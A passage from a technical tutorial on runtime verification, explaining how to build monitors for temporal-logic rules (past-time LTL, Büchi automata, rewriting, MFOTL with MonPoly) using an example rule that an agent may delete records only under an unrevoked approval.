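| 5 | delete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 6 | approve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | delete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The approval at step 1 makes the "since" formula true, and it stays true until the revocation at step 4. Steps 3 and 5 have the same event, but the program reaches different results only because pre[2] differs.

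The whole rule remains violated from step 5 onwards, but the last column returns to 1 at step 6 because the program evaluates the condition inside the G afresh at each step. It therefore reports every unauthorised deletion separately, which is usually what an operator wants. To track the verdict on the whole rule as well, a tool can store one more bit, which it sets at the first report and never clears.

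### Time and memory

The program makes six assignments per event, or 42 for this log, not counting the copying of *now* into *pre*. For a trace of n events and a formula with m + 1 subformulas, the running time is proportional to n × m. The two arrays take 2(m + 1) bits, which is 12 bits here. Storing the full table would take 42 bits for this log and six million bits for a million events. Generating the program takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

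Havelund and Roşu thought it would be hard to find a faster algorithm for practical use. They expected the generated code to run very fast because it consists of operations on single bits and the arrays fit in a processor's cache. However, the paper gives no timings, and the count above treats evaluating an atomic proposition as a single quick operation. Checking whether an event is a deletion is quick, but a proposition such as "this record is older than seven years" might need a database query, which would take far longer than all the bit operations together.

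Speed matters most when the monitor is part of the program it observes, because the program is delayed while the monitor runs. Havelund and Roşu call this arrangement *inline* monitoring, and it was their main reason for optimising the code. Inline monitoring also shows exactly where in the program an event occurred. Like Temporal Rover, their design replaces formulas in the source code with code that checks them and raises an error when the program violates one. They had scripts that did this for future-time formulas but had not yet written one for past-time formulas.

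### Keeping only the bits the next step needs

Most of the bits in *pre* are never read. In the running rule, only pre[2] affects the next step, so 1 of the 12 bits has to be carried over. After removing the others and simplifying, the program becomes:

```
in_force ← 0
for each event e:
    if e is approve: in_force ← 1
    else if e is revoke: in_force ← 0
    if e is delete and in_force = 0: report a violation
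```

A competent programmer would probably have written the same code by hand. The algorithm is useful because it produces equally economical code for rules with several nested conditions, where a programmer could easily make a mistake.

Havelund and Roşu give the example start p → [q, end (r ∨ s)). Whenever p becomes true, q must have been true at some time, and "r or s" must not have stopped being true at any step since then, including the current one. The formula has nine subformulas, so the plain program keeps 18 bits, but only three of them carry information to the next step, one for each temporal operator.

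Rewriting the assignments as nested if-then-else expressions can also avoid unnecessary work, because the program then evaluates a proposition only when its value could matter. In the short program above, for example, the "else" means that the program does not test for a revocation if it has already found an approval. The paper's procedure for rewriting the assignments generates every correct expression and chooses the shortest, although the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. It ignores differences in how much computation the propositions require, which the paper leaves to future work.

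The optimised expression printed for the interval in the example is wrong in one case. Suppose r was true and the interval was false at the previous step, and now q is true while r and s are both false. Since "r or s" has just stopped being true, the interval should be false, but the expression makes it true. The unoptimised program gets this case right. A developer who optimises a monitor would therefore benefit from running both versions on the same traces and comparing the results.

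Roşu later gave a method that directly produces the version that uses less memory. For a formula with k temporal operators, the monitor carries k bits from one step to the next, and the time per event is still proportional to the formula's length. The monitor processes inner operators before outer ones. "Since" uses the newly computed values of the formulas inside it, while "previously" uses the value stored at the preceding step.

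He also proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose an agent manages k types of record, each with its own approvals and revocations, and may delete a record only while an approval for its type is in force. The next event could be a deletion of any type, so the monitor must track the status of all k approvals. Distinguishing the 2^k possible combinations takes k bits. Some formulas need less. For example, "once once approve" has two temporal operators but means the same as "once approve", which needs only one bit.

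### Starting in the middle of a run

The step-1 values in the table of recurrences follow from Havelund and Roşu's assumption that nothing was changing before monitoring began. They reason that a monitor may start at any point in a program's execution, and that this assumption is the best guess about the unobserved states before that point.

This is a sensible guess for lasting conditions. Suppose a rule requires an approval before a session becomes privileged, written start privileged → once approve. If monitoring begins in the middle of a privileged session, start privileged is false at step 1, so the monitor raises no alarm. If "previously privileged" were false at step 1, the monitor would require an approval that may have been given long before. But the guess also makes the monitor miss a violation if the session became privileged without approval at the step where monitoring began.

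For the running rule, assuming an unchanging past means assuming that no approval is in force unless the first event is an approval. A late start can therefore cause false alarms but never a missed violation among the events the monitor reads. On the example log, starting at step 2 or 3 causes the false alarm at step 3 described earlier, and starting at step 7 causes another at step 7. A monitor that starts at step 4, 5 or 6 makes no mistakes. Any error in the bit lasts only until the first approval or revocation, which sets the bit correctly whatever its previous value.

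With other rules, a monitor that starts late can miss violations, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. If the running example used weak since, a monitor starting at step 5 would accept the unauthorised deletion because it would have observed no revocation. The problem is worse for a rule that forbids deletion after a legal hold, delete → ¬once hold. If the hold came before monitoring began, the monitor would accept every deletion until it observed another hold.

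Roşu used a different convention in his later work, under which every atomic proposition and past operator is false before the first event. He noted that this might not always be the best choice but that other conventions were no harder to implement. His published algorithm does not always follow his definition. The definition makes "previously ¬revoke" true at step 1, because revoke was false before the trace began, but the algorithm starts with every stored bit at 0, which makes the formula false.

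Giving the monitor the information it lacks is better than changing the convention. The monitor stores only a few bits about the past, so an operator can save them when it stops and restore them when it restarts, provided that no events occur in between. On the first run, the organisation can set the bit from its own record of current approvals. If no such record exists, the monitor can mark the bit as unknown and return an inconclusive verdict on deletions until the first approval or revocation.

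### Rewriting as an alternative to generated code

The recurrences can also be used without generating a program for each formula. *Efficient monitoring of safety properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2004) presents two algorithms for rules of the form "always P", where P is a past-time formula. One generates code, with further optimisations to save time and memory. The other uses *rewriting*, which means replacing expressions according to fixed rules until no rule applies.

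Evaluating "since" at step 4 of the example log illustrates the general method. The recurrence turns ¬revoke S approve into "approve now or (¬revoke now and the old value)". The current event is a revocation and the old value is true, so this becomes "false or (false and true)", which simplifies to false. That result becomes the old value for step 5.

A general-purpose engine has to work through the formula's structure while the system runs, whereas a generator does this once, before the system runs, and leaves only the bit operations. Havelund and Roşu had made a similar comparison with MaC in 2002. MaC stored each formula as a tree and went through all of it at every evaluation, while their generator produced a special-purpose program.

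Rewriting is attractive for trying out a logic because the definitions of its operators can serve directly as the program. Havelund and Roşu (2001) found that Maude, a language and engine for rewriting, was a good notation for future-time formulas and efficient enough for their experiments. In their monitoring tool for Java, described in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, Maude could either check the requirements itself or translate them into efficient data structures for checking in Java. Rewriting can also produce the monitor's code. Roşu's later generator is a short Maude program that takes 46 rewriting steps to write the monitor for a formula with three temporal operators.

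### Safety rules that are expensive to monitor

These monitors need few computing resources because of the language in which the rules are written. The previous section gave a safety rule that no program can monitor, and Roşu proved more generally that monitoring a safety property can be arbitrarily hard. His construction starts from any set S of whole numbers. For the example agent, the rule is that the number k of reads before the first deletion must belong to S. Nothing after the first deletion matters, and an agent that only reads also complies.

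Monitoring this rule is exactly as hard as deciding which numbers belong to S. Given a program that decides membership, a monitor can count the reads and run the program on that count at the first deletion. Conversely, a monitor can be used to decide whether 50 belongs to S by feeding it 50 reads and then a deletion. If S is the set of even numbers, one bit of memory is enough. If S contains the numbers of all programs that halt on every input, monitoring the rule is even harder than the halting problem.

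Roşu also warns against judging a monitor only by the time it takes per event. A monitor that adds each event to a list does almost no work per event but needs unlimited memory. If S is the set of prime numbers, deciding membership is easy, but the monitor must keep a count that can grow without limit. The complexity of monitoring therefore has to include the size of the monitor's state.

In a past-time LTL rule, this kind of difficulty can come only from the atomic propositions. The rule G(delete → lawful) takes only a few symbols to write, and the generated monitor needs no memory. But some other program still has to decide whether each deletion is lawful, and the algorithm does not help with that.

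Monitoring a rule can take a lot of memory, even in a language where monitoring is always possible. A regular expression is a pattern for sequences, built from single events by choice, joining and repetition. Roşu's example describes a one-time access key that is activated, used at most once, and then closed. A monitor for an ordinary regular expression needs memory proportional to the expression's length. *Extended* regular expressions add complement, which matches every sequence that a given pattern does not. Complement is convenient for safety rules because an author can describe a forbidden sequence, such as a revocation followed by a deletion with no approval in between, and then take its complement.

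Roşu proved that monitoring extended regular expressions takes *non-elementary* space, meaning that the memory needed eventually outgrows every stack of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n). Roşu constructed a safety rule for each n, with an expression whose length grows no faster than n³. Any monitor for the nth rule needs memory on the order of a stack of n twos with n at the top. For n = 3 this is 2^(2^(2^3)) = 2^256, or about 10^77 bits.

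A simplified version shows why the monitor needs so much memory. Suppose the trace first lists the records that the agent may delete, each identified by n bits, and then lists the records it does delete. Every record in the second list must appear in the first. When the first list ends, the monitor must remember which records were on it, because any of them might come next. There are 2^n possible records and so 2^(2^n) possible sets of them, and telling these sets apart takes 2^n bits. Roşu's rules replace the lists with sets of sets, then sets of sets of sets, and so on. Each level of nesting adds another exponential to the memory needed, but makes the expression only a little longer and adds only a few complements.

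A monitor that delays its verdict still needs this much space, because the proof also covers monitors that report a violation late. Storing the whole trace and checking it afterwards does not help either, since the trace can become that long. The result corrected a claim, published by Roşu and a colleague in 2003, that exponential space was enough.

Past-time LTL allows unlimited negation and still needs only one bit per temporal operator, because each subformula has a single truth value at each step and "not" reverses it. By contrast, a regular expression that joins two patterns matches if *any* way of cutting the sequence in two works, so its complement has to rule out every cut. The known way to build a machine for an expression with complements may increase the machine's size exponentially at each nested complement.

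Translating Roşu's rules into past-time LTL would not let a team monitor them with little memory, because his lower bound applies to any monitor for those rules, whatever language their author used. A past-time formula with k temporal operators has a monitor that carries k bits, so a formula for the third rule, if one exists, would need on the order of 10^77 temporal operators. In past-time LTL, a rule that needs a large memory also needs a long formula, so its author can see the memory requirement before building the monitor.

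## Building a monitor from a future-time formula

Since "until" depends on steps that have not happened yet, a monitor for a future-time formula has to track what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Bauer and colleagues turn any LTL formula into a machine that does this and gives the LTL3 verdicts (violated, satisfied or inconclusive) at the earliest possible event. The machine was tiny for most of the formulas they tried, but for some fairly short formulas it is too large for any computer to store.

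### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton moves between a finite number of states as it reads events. It accepts a finite trace if it finishes in a state labelled *accepting*. An infinite trace never finishes, so a *Büchi automaton* accepts one if some run through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often.

The word "some" allows for *nondeterminism*: a state may have several transitions for the same event, or none. A run ends at an event for which it has no transition, but the automaton still accepts the trace if another run succeeds. *Efficient Monitoring of ω-languages* (d'Amorim and Roșu, 2005) gives an example in which one event may occur only finitely often. If that event is a deletion, the automaton needs two states. On every event, the first state has one transition back to itself and another to the second state. The second state is accepting and loops on every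 event except a deletion, for which it has no transition. A trace with finitely many deletions has a successful run, which moves to the second state at the last deletion. No deterministic Büchi automaton can accept exactly these traces, because nothing in the trace so far shows which deletion is the last.

A program translates an LTL formula into an automaton in which each state represents a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. "p U q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p U q" is true at the next step. Each case becomes a transition. The first removes the requirement that "p U q" hold, and the second carries it to the next state. The acceptance condition rules out runs that carry the requirement forward forever.

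### From formula to monitor in six steps

1. Write down the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which the automaton accepts at least one infinite continuation.
4. Treat each as an ordinary finite automaton whose accepting states are the marked ones.
5. Make both automata deterministic.
6. Run the two side by side as one machine, attach a verdict to each pair of states, and merge states that behave identically.

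After step 4, the first automaton accepts the finite traces that can still comply with the rule, and the second accepts those that can still violate it. The verdict is "violated" if the first rejects the trace, "satisfied" if the second rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept it. Starting from both the formula and its negation avoids complementing a Büchi automaton, since negating a formula only means adding one symbol.

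Step 3 lets the monitor report a violation early. It marks a state if a run from that state can reach a loop containing an accepting state. A program can check this in time proportional to the automaton's size. In the earlier example, an agent must delete a temporary file at some point and must delete nothing after a revocation. If the revocation comes before any deletion, the agent must both delete eventually and never delete. A run can postpone the deletion forever, but the automaton never accepts such a run. The state is therefore unmarked, and the monitor reports the violation at the revocation.

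Step 5 uses the *subset construction*. Each state of the new automaton is the set of all old states that some run could have reached on the trace so far. This method works for finite automata but not for Büchi automata, which are much harder to make deterministic, so step 4 has to come first.

### The running rule

The future form of the running rule is (¬delete W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬delete W approve)). Its Büchi automaton needs two accepting states, *barred* and *free*, and starts in *barred*.

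| State | approve | read | delete | revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barred | free | barred | none | barred |
| free | free | free | free | barred |

The negation requires an unauthorised deletion at some point. Such a deletion comes after a stretch without approvals that began at the start of the trace or at a revocation. The automaton for the negation has three states: *before* (the stretch has not begun), *exposed* (it has begun, with no approval so far) and *broken* (the deletion has happened). A run may start in *before* or *exposed*, and only *broken* is accepting.

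| State | approve | read | delete | revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | before | before | before | before or exposed |
| exposed | none | exposed | broken | exposed |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

Every state in both automata has an accepted continuation, so step 3 marks them all. The next table shows how the sets of reachable states change over the example log.

| Step | Event | Automaton for the rule | Automaton for the negation | Verdict |
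|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | {barred} | {before, exposed} | inconclusive |
| 1 | approve | {free} | {before} | inconclusive |
| 2 | read | {free} | {before} | inconclusive |
| 3 | delete | {free} | {before} | inconclusive |
| 4 | revoke | {barred} | {before, exposed} | inconclusive |
| 5 | delete | { } | {before, broken} | violated |
| 6 | approve | { } | {before, broken} | violated |
| 7 | delete | { } | {before, broken} | violated |

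One more pair is possible. If a revocation follows a violation, the second set becomes {before, exposed, broken}. The verdict stays "violated" from then on, so step 6 merges this pair with the one above and leaves three states:

| State | approve | read | delete | revoke | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not approved | approved | not approved | violated | not approved | inconclusive |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | not approved | inconclusive |
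| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The monitor's first two states correspond to the two values of the bit in_force in the past-time program. That program reports each unauthorised deletion separately, while this monitor stays in its third state after the first one. To get separate reports, a developer can make the deletion transition from "not approved" loop back to "not approved" and raise an alarm each time it is taken.

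### Where the exponentials arise

Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially. In step 2, a state is a set of subformulas, and m subformulas have 2^m sets. d'Amorim and Roșu measured Büchi automata of 5, 9 and 17 states for formulas that required one, two and three events to happen eventually, along with other conditions. Each additional event roughly doubled the number of combinations of events still outstanding. In step 5, an automaton with N states has 2^N sets of states, so if N is 2^m, the result can have 2^(2^m) states.

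Minimisation in step 6 often removes most of these states, but sometimes it cannot. Suppose a log lists n-bit blocks, each introduced by the event "block". The event "marker" then introduces one last block, which must differ from all the earlier ones. With n = 3, the trace "block 0 1 1, block 1 0 0, marker 0 1 1" breaks the rule. Writing Xⁱ for i "next" operators in a row, the rule is

**G(block → (D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ))**

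where Dᵢ means that the two blocks differ in bit i:

**Dᵢ = (Xⁱ zero ∧ G(marker → Xⁱ one)) ∨ (Xⁱ one ∧ G(marker → Xⁱ zero))**

As with the list of deletable records in the previous section, a deterministic monitor must store which blocks have occurred, because any of them might come next. For n = 3 there are 8 possible blocks and 2^8 = 256 sets of them, so the monitor needs at least 256 states, or 8 bits of memory. For n = 10 there are 1,024 blocks, so it needs 1,024 bits, or about 10^308 states. The formula has only 2n(n + 1) "next" operators, or 220 for n = 10.

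Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, use a closely related rule to prove that the double exponential is unavoidable. They show that an automaton for the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length L needs at most 2^(2^(cL)) states, and that for some formulas it needs at least 2^(2^(d√L)), where c and d are constants. The square root appears because the formula for n-bit blocks has a length proportional to n². Bauer and colleagues quote the lower bound with L in place of √L, which is a stronger bound than this proof supports.

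The lower bound also applies to nondeterministic automata, as the three-bit example illustrates. Once all eight blocks have occurred, the marker itself completes a bad prefix, since no unused block is left. To recognise that prefix, an automaton must confirm that all eight have occurred, and following several runs does not help. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton *tight* if it accepts every bad prefix, and *fine* if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. A fine automaton for this rule can be far smaller, because each run picks one earlier block, stores its n bits and compares them with the last block.

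### The price of the past form

Like the rules in Roşu's proof, the block rule needs the same amount of memory whether it is written in past-time or future-time logic. A past-time monitor stores one bit per temporal operator, so any equivalent past-time formula must contain at least 2^n temporal operators. That is 1,024 operators for n = 10, compared with 241 in the future-time formula, and over a million for n = 20, compared with 881.

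The obvious past form is long because it has to list every possible block, requiring that if the last block was 000 then 000 did not occur before, and so on up to 111. The future form avoids this list because it can use "next" from two places to refer to the same bit position in each.

Bauer and colleagues give similar reasons for the lower complexity of other monitoring methods. Some methods support only part of LTL, some use a variant in which certain properties require longer formulas, and some replace the single deterministic machine with several that work together, which adds overhead while the system runs.

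### Measured sizes

Bauer and colleagues also measured the monitors for the 54 monitorable formulas in the collection behind Dwyer's patterns. The worst case did not occur. The number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and every monitor had fewer states than its two Büchi automata together. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Most of these are transitions, because the count includes one from each state for every possible combination of propositions. A rule with four propositions has 16 combinations, so even a six-state monitor has 96 transitions.

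These figures give no assurance about rules like the one about blocks, which compare data from distant parts of the trace.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

Another approach skips automata altogether and uses the formula itself as the monitor's state. Havelund and Rosu (2001), in *Monitoring Programs using Rewriting*, published an early version for NASA's PathExplorer. After each event, the program replaces the current formula with one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. It evaluates atomic propositions on the current event and handles the temporal operators as follows:

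- X p becomes p.
- F p becomes "p rewritten, or F p".
- G p becomes "p rewritten, and G p".
- p U q becomes "q rewritten, or both p rewritten and p U q".

Weak until follows the same pattern as until. For the running rule, let B stand for ¬delete W approve and R for G(revoke → B), so that the initial formula is B ∧ R. The approval at step 1 satisfies B and leaves R, which the events at steps 2 and 3 do not change. The next two steps are:

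- **Step 4, revoke.** The condition inside R now requires B. The current event is neither an approval nor a deletion, so B carries over to the next step, and R becomes B ∧ R.
- **Step 5, delete.** A deletion without an approval makes B false, so B ∧ R becomes false and the program reports a violation.

The only formulas that occur are B ∧ R, R and false, which correspond to the three states of the automaton.

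The block rule shows how much a formula can grow. After "block 0 1 1", the program has added the condition

**G(marker → X one) ∨ G(marker → X X zero) ∨ G(marker → X X X zero)**

which means that the last block must differ from 011. Each new block adds another such condition, up to 8 for n = 3 and 1,024 for n = 10. Roşu and Havelund, in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, prove that the formula can grow at most exponentially in its original length, and that some formulas do grow exponentially.

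Rewriting event by event is still far better than evaluating the definition of LTL directly on a stored trace. Roşu and Havelund tried direct evaluation on a traffic-light rule that after green, no red may come until yellow. On 1,000 events, the rule took 3 seconds and its negation took 1,000 seconds. On 10,000 events, the negation had not finished after running overnight. Storing and reusing earlier results made the event-by-event method almost ten times faster.

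The method was used to test the 35,000-line controller of NASA's K9 rover. A tool generated plans along with temporal formulas that each execution had to satisfy, such as "whenever action a starts, it eventually succeeds". LTL3 would never give a verdict on that formula. But a test run ends, and Roşu and Havelund evaluate the formula as if the last event repeated forever. An action that has started but not succeeded by the end of the run therefore violates the formula.

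Treating a log's last entry as if it repeated suits lasting conditions better than momentary events. For example, G(delete → X ¬delete) forbids two deletions in a row. If a log ends with a single deletion, the imaginary repetition counts as a second one and breaks the rule.

### Making the automaton deterministic during the run

The third approach carries out steps 1 to 4 in advance but performs the subset construction as the trace arrives. The monitor stores the current set of states for each nondeterministic automaton and updates both sets after every event, as in the table for the seven-event log. It computes only the sets that the trace reaches. An automaton with N states needs only N bits for its current set, whereas the complete deterministic automaton could have 2^N states.

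d'Amorim and Roșu built a monitor of this kind and proved that it reports a violation at exactly the shortest bad prefix, when the set of states becomes empty. They also merged all the states from which the monitor could never report a violation. This reduced some automata with as many as 12 states and 51 transitions to one of each, which tells the user that the rule is not worth monitoring for violations.

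Their tool also reduces the work of evaluating propositions, which the optimised past-time monitors did not account for. It takes estimates of how much work each proposition requires and how likely it is to be true, then searches for the testing order with the least expected work. In one example with three propositions, testing all of them takes 35 units of work per event, but a good order reduces the expected work to 30 by skipping a test when its result cannot matter. The saving could be much larger if one proposition required a database query.

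Delaying the subset construction removes only one of the two exponentials. Havelund and Peled (2023) report in *On monitoring linear temporal properties* that processing each event takes time and memory exponential in the length of the formula. They use a version of the block rule to show that exponential memory is sometimes unavoidable.

Havelund and Peled also examine how long it takes to check, after every event, whether a verdict is still possible. With this check, a monitor could stop as soon as no verdict can be reached. Doing the check entirely during the run can take doubly exponential time per event, which they consider hardly reasonable for online monitoring. Building the necessary automata beforehand brings the time per event back down to a single exponential. They prove that deciding in advance whether a formula is monitorable is EXPSPACE-complete, so any method needs essentially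 exponential memory in the worst case.

### Shortest and informative bad prefixes

Rewriting can report a violation later than the automaton methods do. In the block example, once all eight blocks have occurred, the shortest bad prefix ends at the marker. A rewriting program then holds eight conditions. No last block can satisfy all of them, but the program simplifies them using only propositional logic, which treats "the next bit is zero" and "the next bit is one" as unrelated statements. It therefore reports the violation only when the third bit arrives. Roşu and Havelund give a formula that is false from the start, but their method detects this only at the end of the trace. Running a validity checker after each event would remove these delays, but they say such checks take a great deal of computation.

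The monitor makes the later report at the end of an informative prefix, when the step-by-step refutation is complete. Kupferman and Vardi define such a prefix by attaching a list of obligations to each step. The list at step 1 includes the negation of the rule. At each step, the current event must satisfy each obligation on the list or leave a remainder that goes on the next step's list. The prefix is informative if nothing remains after its last event. For G ¬delete on the trace "read, delete", the negation F delete passes from step 1 to step 2, where the deletion satisfies it.

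Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas into three classes:

- A formula is *intentionally safe* if all its bad prefixes are informative, as with G ¬delete.
- It is *accidentally safe* if every violating trace has an informative prefix, though some bad prefixes are not informative. The block rule is an example.
- It is *pathologically safe* if some violating trace has no informative prefix at all.

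To see how the last case can arise, suppose that an archive must eventually stay locked for good if a deletion ever occurs, and eventually stay unlocked for good if a revocation ever occurs. Both requirements apply only if both events occur. Once both have occurred, no continuation can comply, but a search for a step-by-step refutation never finishes, because each requirement can always wait a little longer. d'Amorim and Roșu ran their tool on a formula of this form. It produced a monitor with 6 states, which reports the violation as soon as the second of the two events occurs. (Bauer and colleagues at one point cite this tool as an example of one that reports only informative prefixes, which contradicts its authors' proof.)

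A monitor that searches only for informative prefixes can use a nondeterministic automaton no larger than the Büchi automaton for the negated formula. This avoids the second exponential blowup, although the monitor must still track sets of states as it runs the automaton. It also gives the user a trace that explains the violation. Kupferman and Vardi expect few practical formulas to be accidentally or pathologically safe, because such formulas contain some redundancy. They suggest warning the user about pathologically safe formulas, which a program can detect using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

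### Choosing a method

An auditor with a complete log can also read it backwards. "Until" then depends on a step that the program has already processed, so the method for past-time formulas works in reverse. Roşu and Havelund's version keeps two bits per subformula and takes time proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula. For the block rule, a program reading backwards reaches the last block first, so it needs to store only that block's n bits and compare them with each earlier block.

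The table gives worst-case costs in terms of the formula's length.

| Method | Preparation | Memory during the run | Time per event | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete automaton | doubly exponential | doubly exponential | one table lookup | at the shortest bad prefix |
| Sets of states | exponential | exponential | exponential | at the shortest bad prefix |
| Rewriting | none | exponential | exponential | sometimes later, at worst when the trace ends |
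| Reading backwards | linear | the whole log, plus two bits per subformula | linear | after the run |

Tracking sets of states does not always save memory. In Bauer and colleagues' measurements, the finished monitors were smaller than the automata they came from, so a program that keeps those automata may need more memory than one that stores the finished monitor, unless it minimises the automata first. A sensible approach is to try building the complete automaton with a size limit, and to track sets of states only if the construction exceeds that limit. If a safety rule has a short past form, as the deletion rule does, the past-time algorithm makes this choice unnecessary, because the time and memory it needs grow only linearly with the formula.

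## Adding time limits and data values

So far an approval has covered deletion in general and has never expired. A more realistic rule is that the agent may delete a record only if someone approved the deletion of that same record within the last 24 hours and nobody has revoked the approval since. LTL has neither clock times nor variables for data. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has both, and the rule becomes

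**G ∀r (delete(r) → (¬revoke(r) S[0,24h] approve(r)))**

The formula adds three things to the earlier one:

- **Data.** An event now carries values, so delete(r) means "the agent deletes record r now".
- **A quantifier.** ∀r means "for every r". Because the same r appears in all three places, only an approval of record r can permit its deletion.
- **A time limit.** Every step has a timestamp, and the interval [0,24h] limits how long ago the approval may have happened.

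The formula "p S_I q" means "p S q" with the added condition that the time from the step where q was true to the current step lies in the interval I. The other temporal operators take intervals in the same way.

A square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it, so a deletion exactly 24 hours after approval complies with [0,24h] but not with [0,24h). The two are easy to mix up. In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) write a 30-day limit as [0,30) in a formula but as [0,30] in the file they give to MonPoly, their monitor for MFOTL. As a result, only the version in the file counts a bank withdrawal made exactly 30 days ago.

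### A table of approvals

The untimed rule needed one bit of memory. The new rule needs a table that maps each approved record to the time of its latest approval:

```
latest ← empty table
for each event e with timestamp t:
    remove entries with a time before t − 24h
    if e is approve(r): latest[r] ← t
    if e is revoke(r): remove r from latest
    if e is delete(r) and r is not in latest: report r
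```

The monitor can discard all but the latest approval of each record, because if an earlier approval is still recent enough and nobody has revoked it, the same is true of the latest one.

| Step | Time | Event | Table afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00 | approve(A) | A: Mon 09:00 | |
| 2 | Mon 10:00 | approve(B) | A: Mon 09:00, B: Mon 10:00 | |
| 3 | Tue 08:00 | delete(A) | A: Mon 09:00, B: Mon 10:00 | complies (23 hours) |
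| 4 | Tue 11:00 | delete(B) | empty | **violation** (25 hours) |
| 5 | Tue 12:00 | approve(C) | C: Tue 12:00 | |
| 6 | Tue 13:00 | delete(D) | C: Tue 12:00 | **violation** (only C has approval) |
| 7 | Tue 14:00 | revoke(C) | empty | |
| 8 | Tue 15:00 | delete(C) | empty | **violation** (revoked) |
| 9 | Tue 16:00 | approve(C) | C: Tue 16:00 | |
| 10 | Tue 17:00 | delete(C) | C: Tue 16:00 | complies (1 hour) |

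An approval still applies after the agent deletes the record. If someone restored record A from a backup at 08:30 on Tuesday, the agent could delete it again until 09:00. An organisation that wants to allow only one deletion per approval has to include that rule in the formula.

The size of the table depends on the number of approved records, not on the length of the log. If nobody approves more than 10,000 distinct records in any 24 hours, the table never has more than 10,000 entries. With 16 bytes for a record's identifier and 8 for the time, that is 240 kilobytes plus overhead. Reads don't add entries, even at a million a day. A limit of 10,000 approvals per calendar day would not guarantee this bound, since 10,000 approvals late on Monday and 10,000 more early on Tuesday can fall within the same 24 hours. Without the time limit, entries would leave the table only when someone revoked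 an approval, so at 10,000 new records a day the table could have 3.65 million entries after a year.

Storing only the latest approval time for each record is not enough if the rule also sets a minimum age for approvals. Suppose an approval takes effect after one hour, so the interval is [1h,24h]. If someone approves a record at 10:00 and again at 12:30, a deletion at 13:00 complies because of the first approval, but the monitor has already replaced that approval's time with the second.

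VeriMon+, the monitor Basin, Dardinier and colleagues present in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, handles such intervals efficiently. Applied to this rule, it keeps one queue of approvals that are too recent and another of approvals in the permitted range. It also keeps two tables, one mapping each record to its latest approval in the range and the other to its earliest approval since the last revocation. A revocation removes the record from both tables but leaves the queues unchanged, which avoids searching them.

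When an approval reaches the minimum age, the monitor compares it with the second table. Suppose someone approves a record at 10:00, revokes the approval at 10:20 and approves the record again at 10:40. At 11:00 the first approval is old enough, but the second table lists 10:40 for this record, so the monitor ignores the 10:00 approval. The agent may delete the record at 11:40 or later.

### Formulas as database queries

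MonPoly finds violations by searching for data values that break the rule. Its user therefore writes the negation of the rule and leaves out the outer G and ∀r:

```
delete(r) AND NOT ((NOT revoke(r)) SINCE[0,24h] approve(r))
```

At every step, MonPoly evaluates this formula from the inside out and stores the result of each part as a finite table, as in a database. The table for delete(r) lists the records deleted at the current step. For "and", MonPoly performs a *join*, which combines rows from two tables when they have the same values for their shared variables. "Or" merges two tables, "there exists" drops a column, and "and not" removes the rows of the first table that match a row of the second.

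At step 3 of the example, the table for delete(r) contains A and the table for the "since" formula contains A and B. MonPoly removes A from the first table because it also appears in the second. This leaves the first table empty, so there is no violation. At step 4, the first table contains B and the second is empty, so B remains and MonPoly reports it with the timestamp.

MonPoly can also compute sums, counts and averages. In Basin and colleagues' example, no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her on day 30 with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the two withdrawals are 40 days apart.

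A table is a set, so identical rows count as one. The formula for this rule therefore includes the step number in each row. Without it, Alice's two equal withdrawals would add up to only $6,000. Two equal withdrawals by the same user at the same step would still merge, so a bank would also need a transaction number in the log. A limit on the number of deletions per day can fail in the same way.

### Negation over unlimited data

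The table for revoke(r) is finite, because only finitely many revocations happen at each step. The table for ¬revoke(r) would have to list every record that nobody is revoking, including those whose identifiers have never occurred. If identifiers can be any string, this table is infinite.

MonPoly therefore accepts a negation only where another part of the formula limits the possible values. In the deletion rule, delete(r) limits the outer negation to records that the agent is deleting now, and approve(r) limits the inner one to records that someone has approved. Before monitoring, MonPoly checks whether the formula meets these conditions and, if not, reports the part that fails.

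Sometimes the author has to rewrite the rule. Basin and colleagues take the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. A first attempt is

```
publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)
```

A violation of this formula is a pair (r, m) in which manager m did not approve report r. If nobody approved the report, every possible value of m gives such a pair, so there are infinitely many violations. The version that works asks only for the report:

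```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

The rewriting also corrects a mistake in the paper's formal statement of the rule, which begins with "for all r, for all m" and so requires *every* manager to approve each report. The second version reports a violation only if no manager approved the report.

The restriction can rule out a formula altogether. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) uses MonPoly as a baseline for its own tool. The researchers could translate one of their formulas directly, but they report no MonPoly results for another because of the limits on negation.

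Two methods lift the restriction, both by replacing the tables. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) represents the possibly infinite sets with automata, which permits negation anywhere. However, a version of MonPoly that uses automata is orders of magnitude slower than the one that uses tables.

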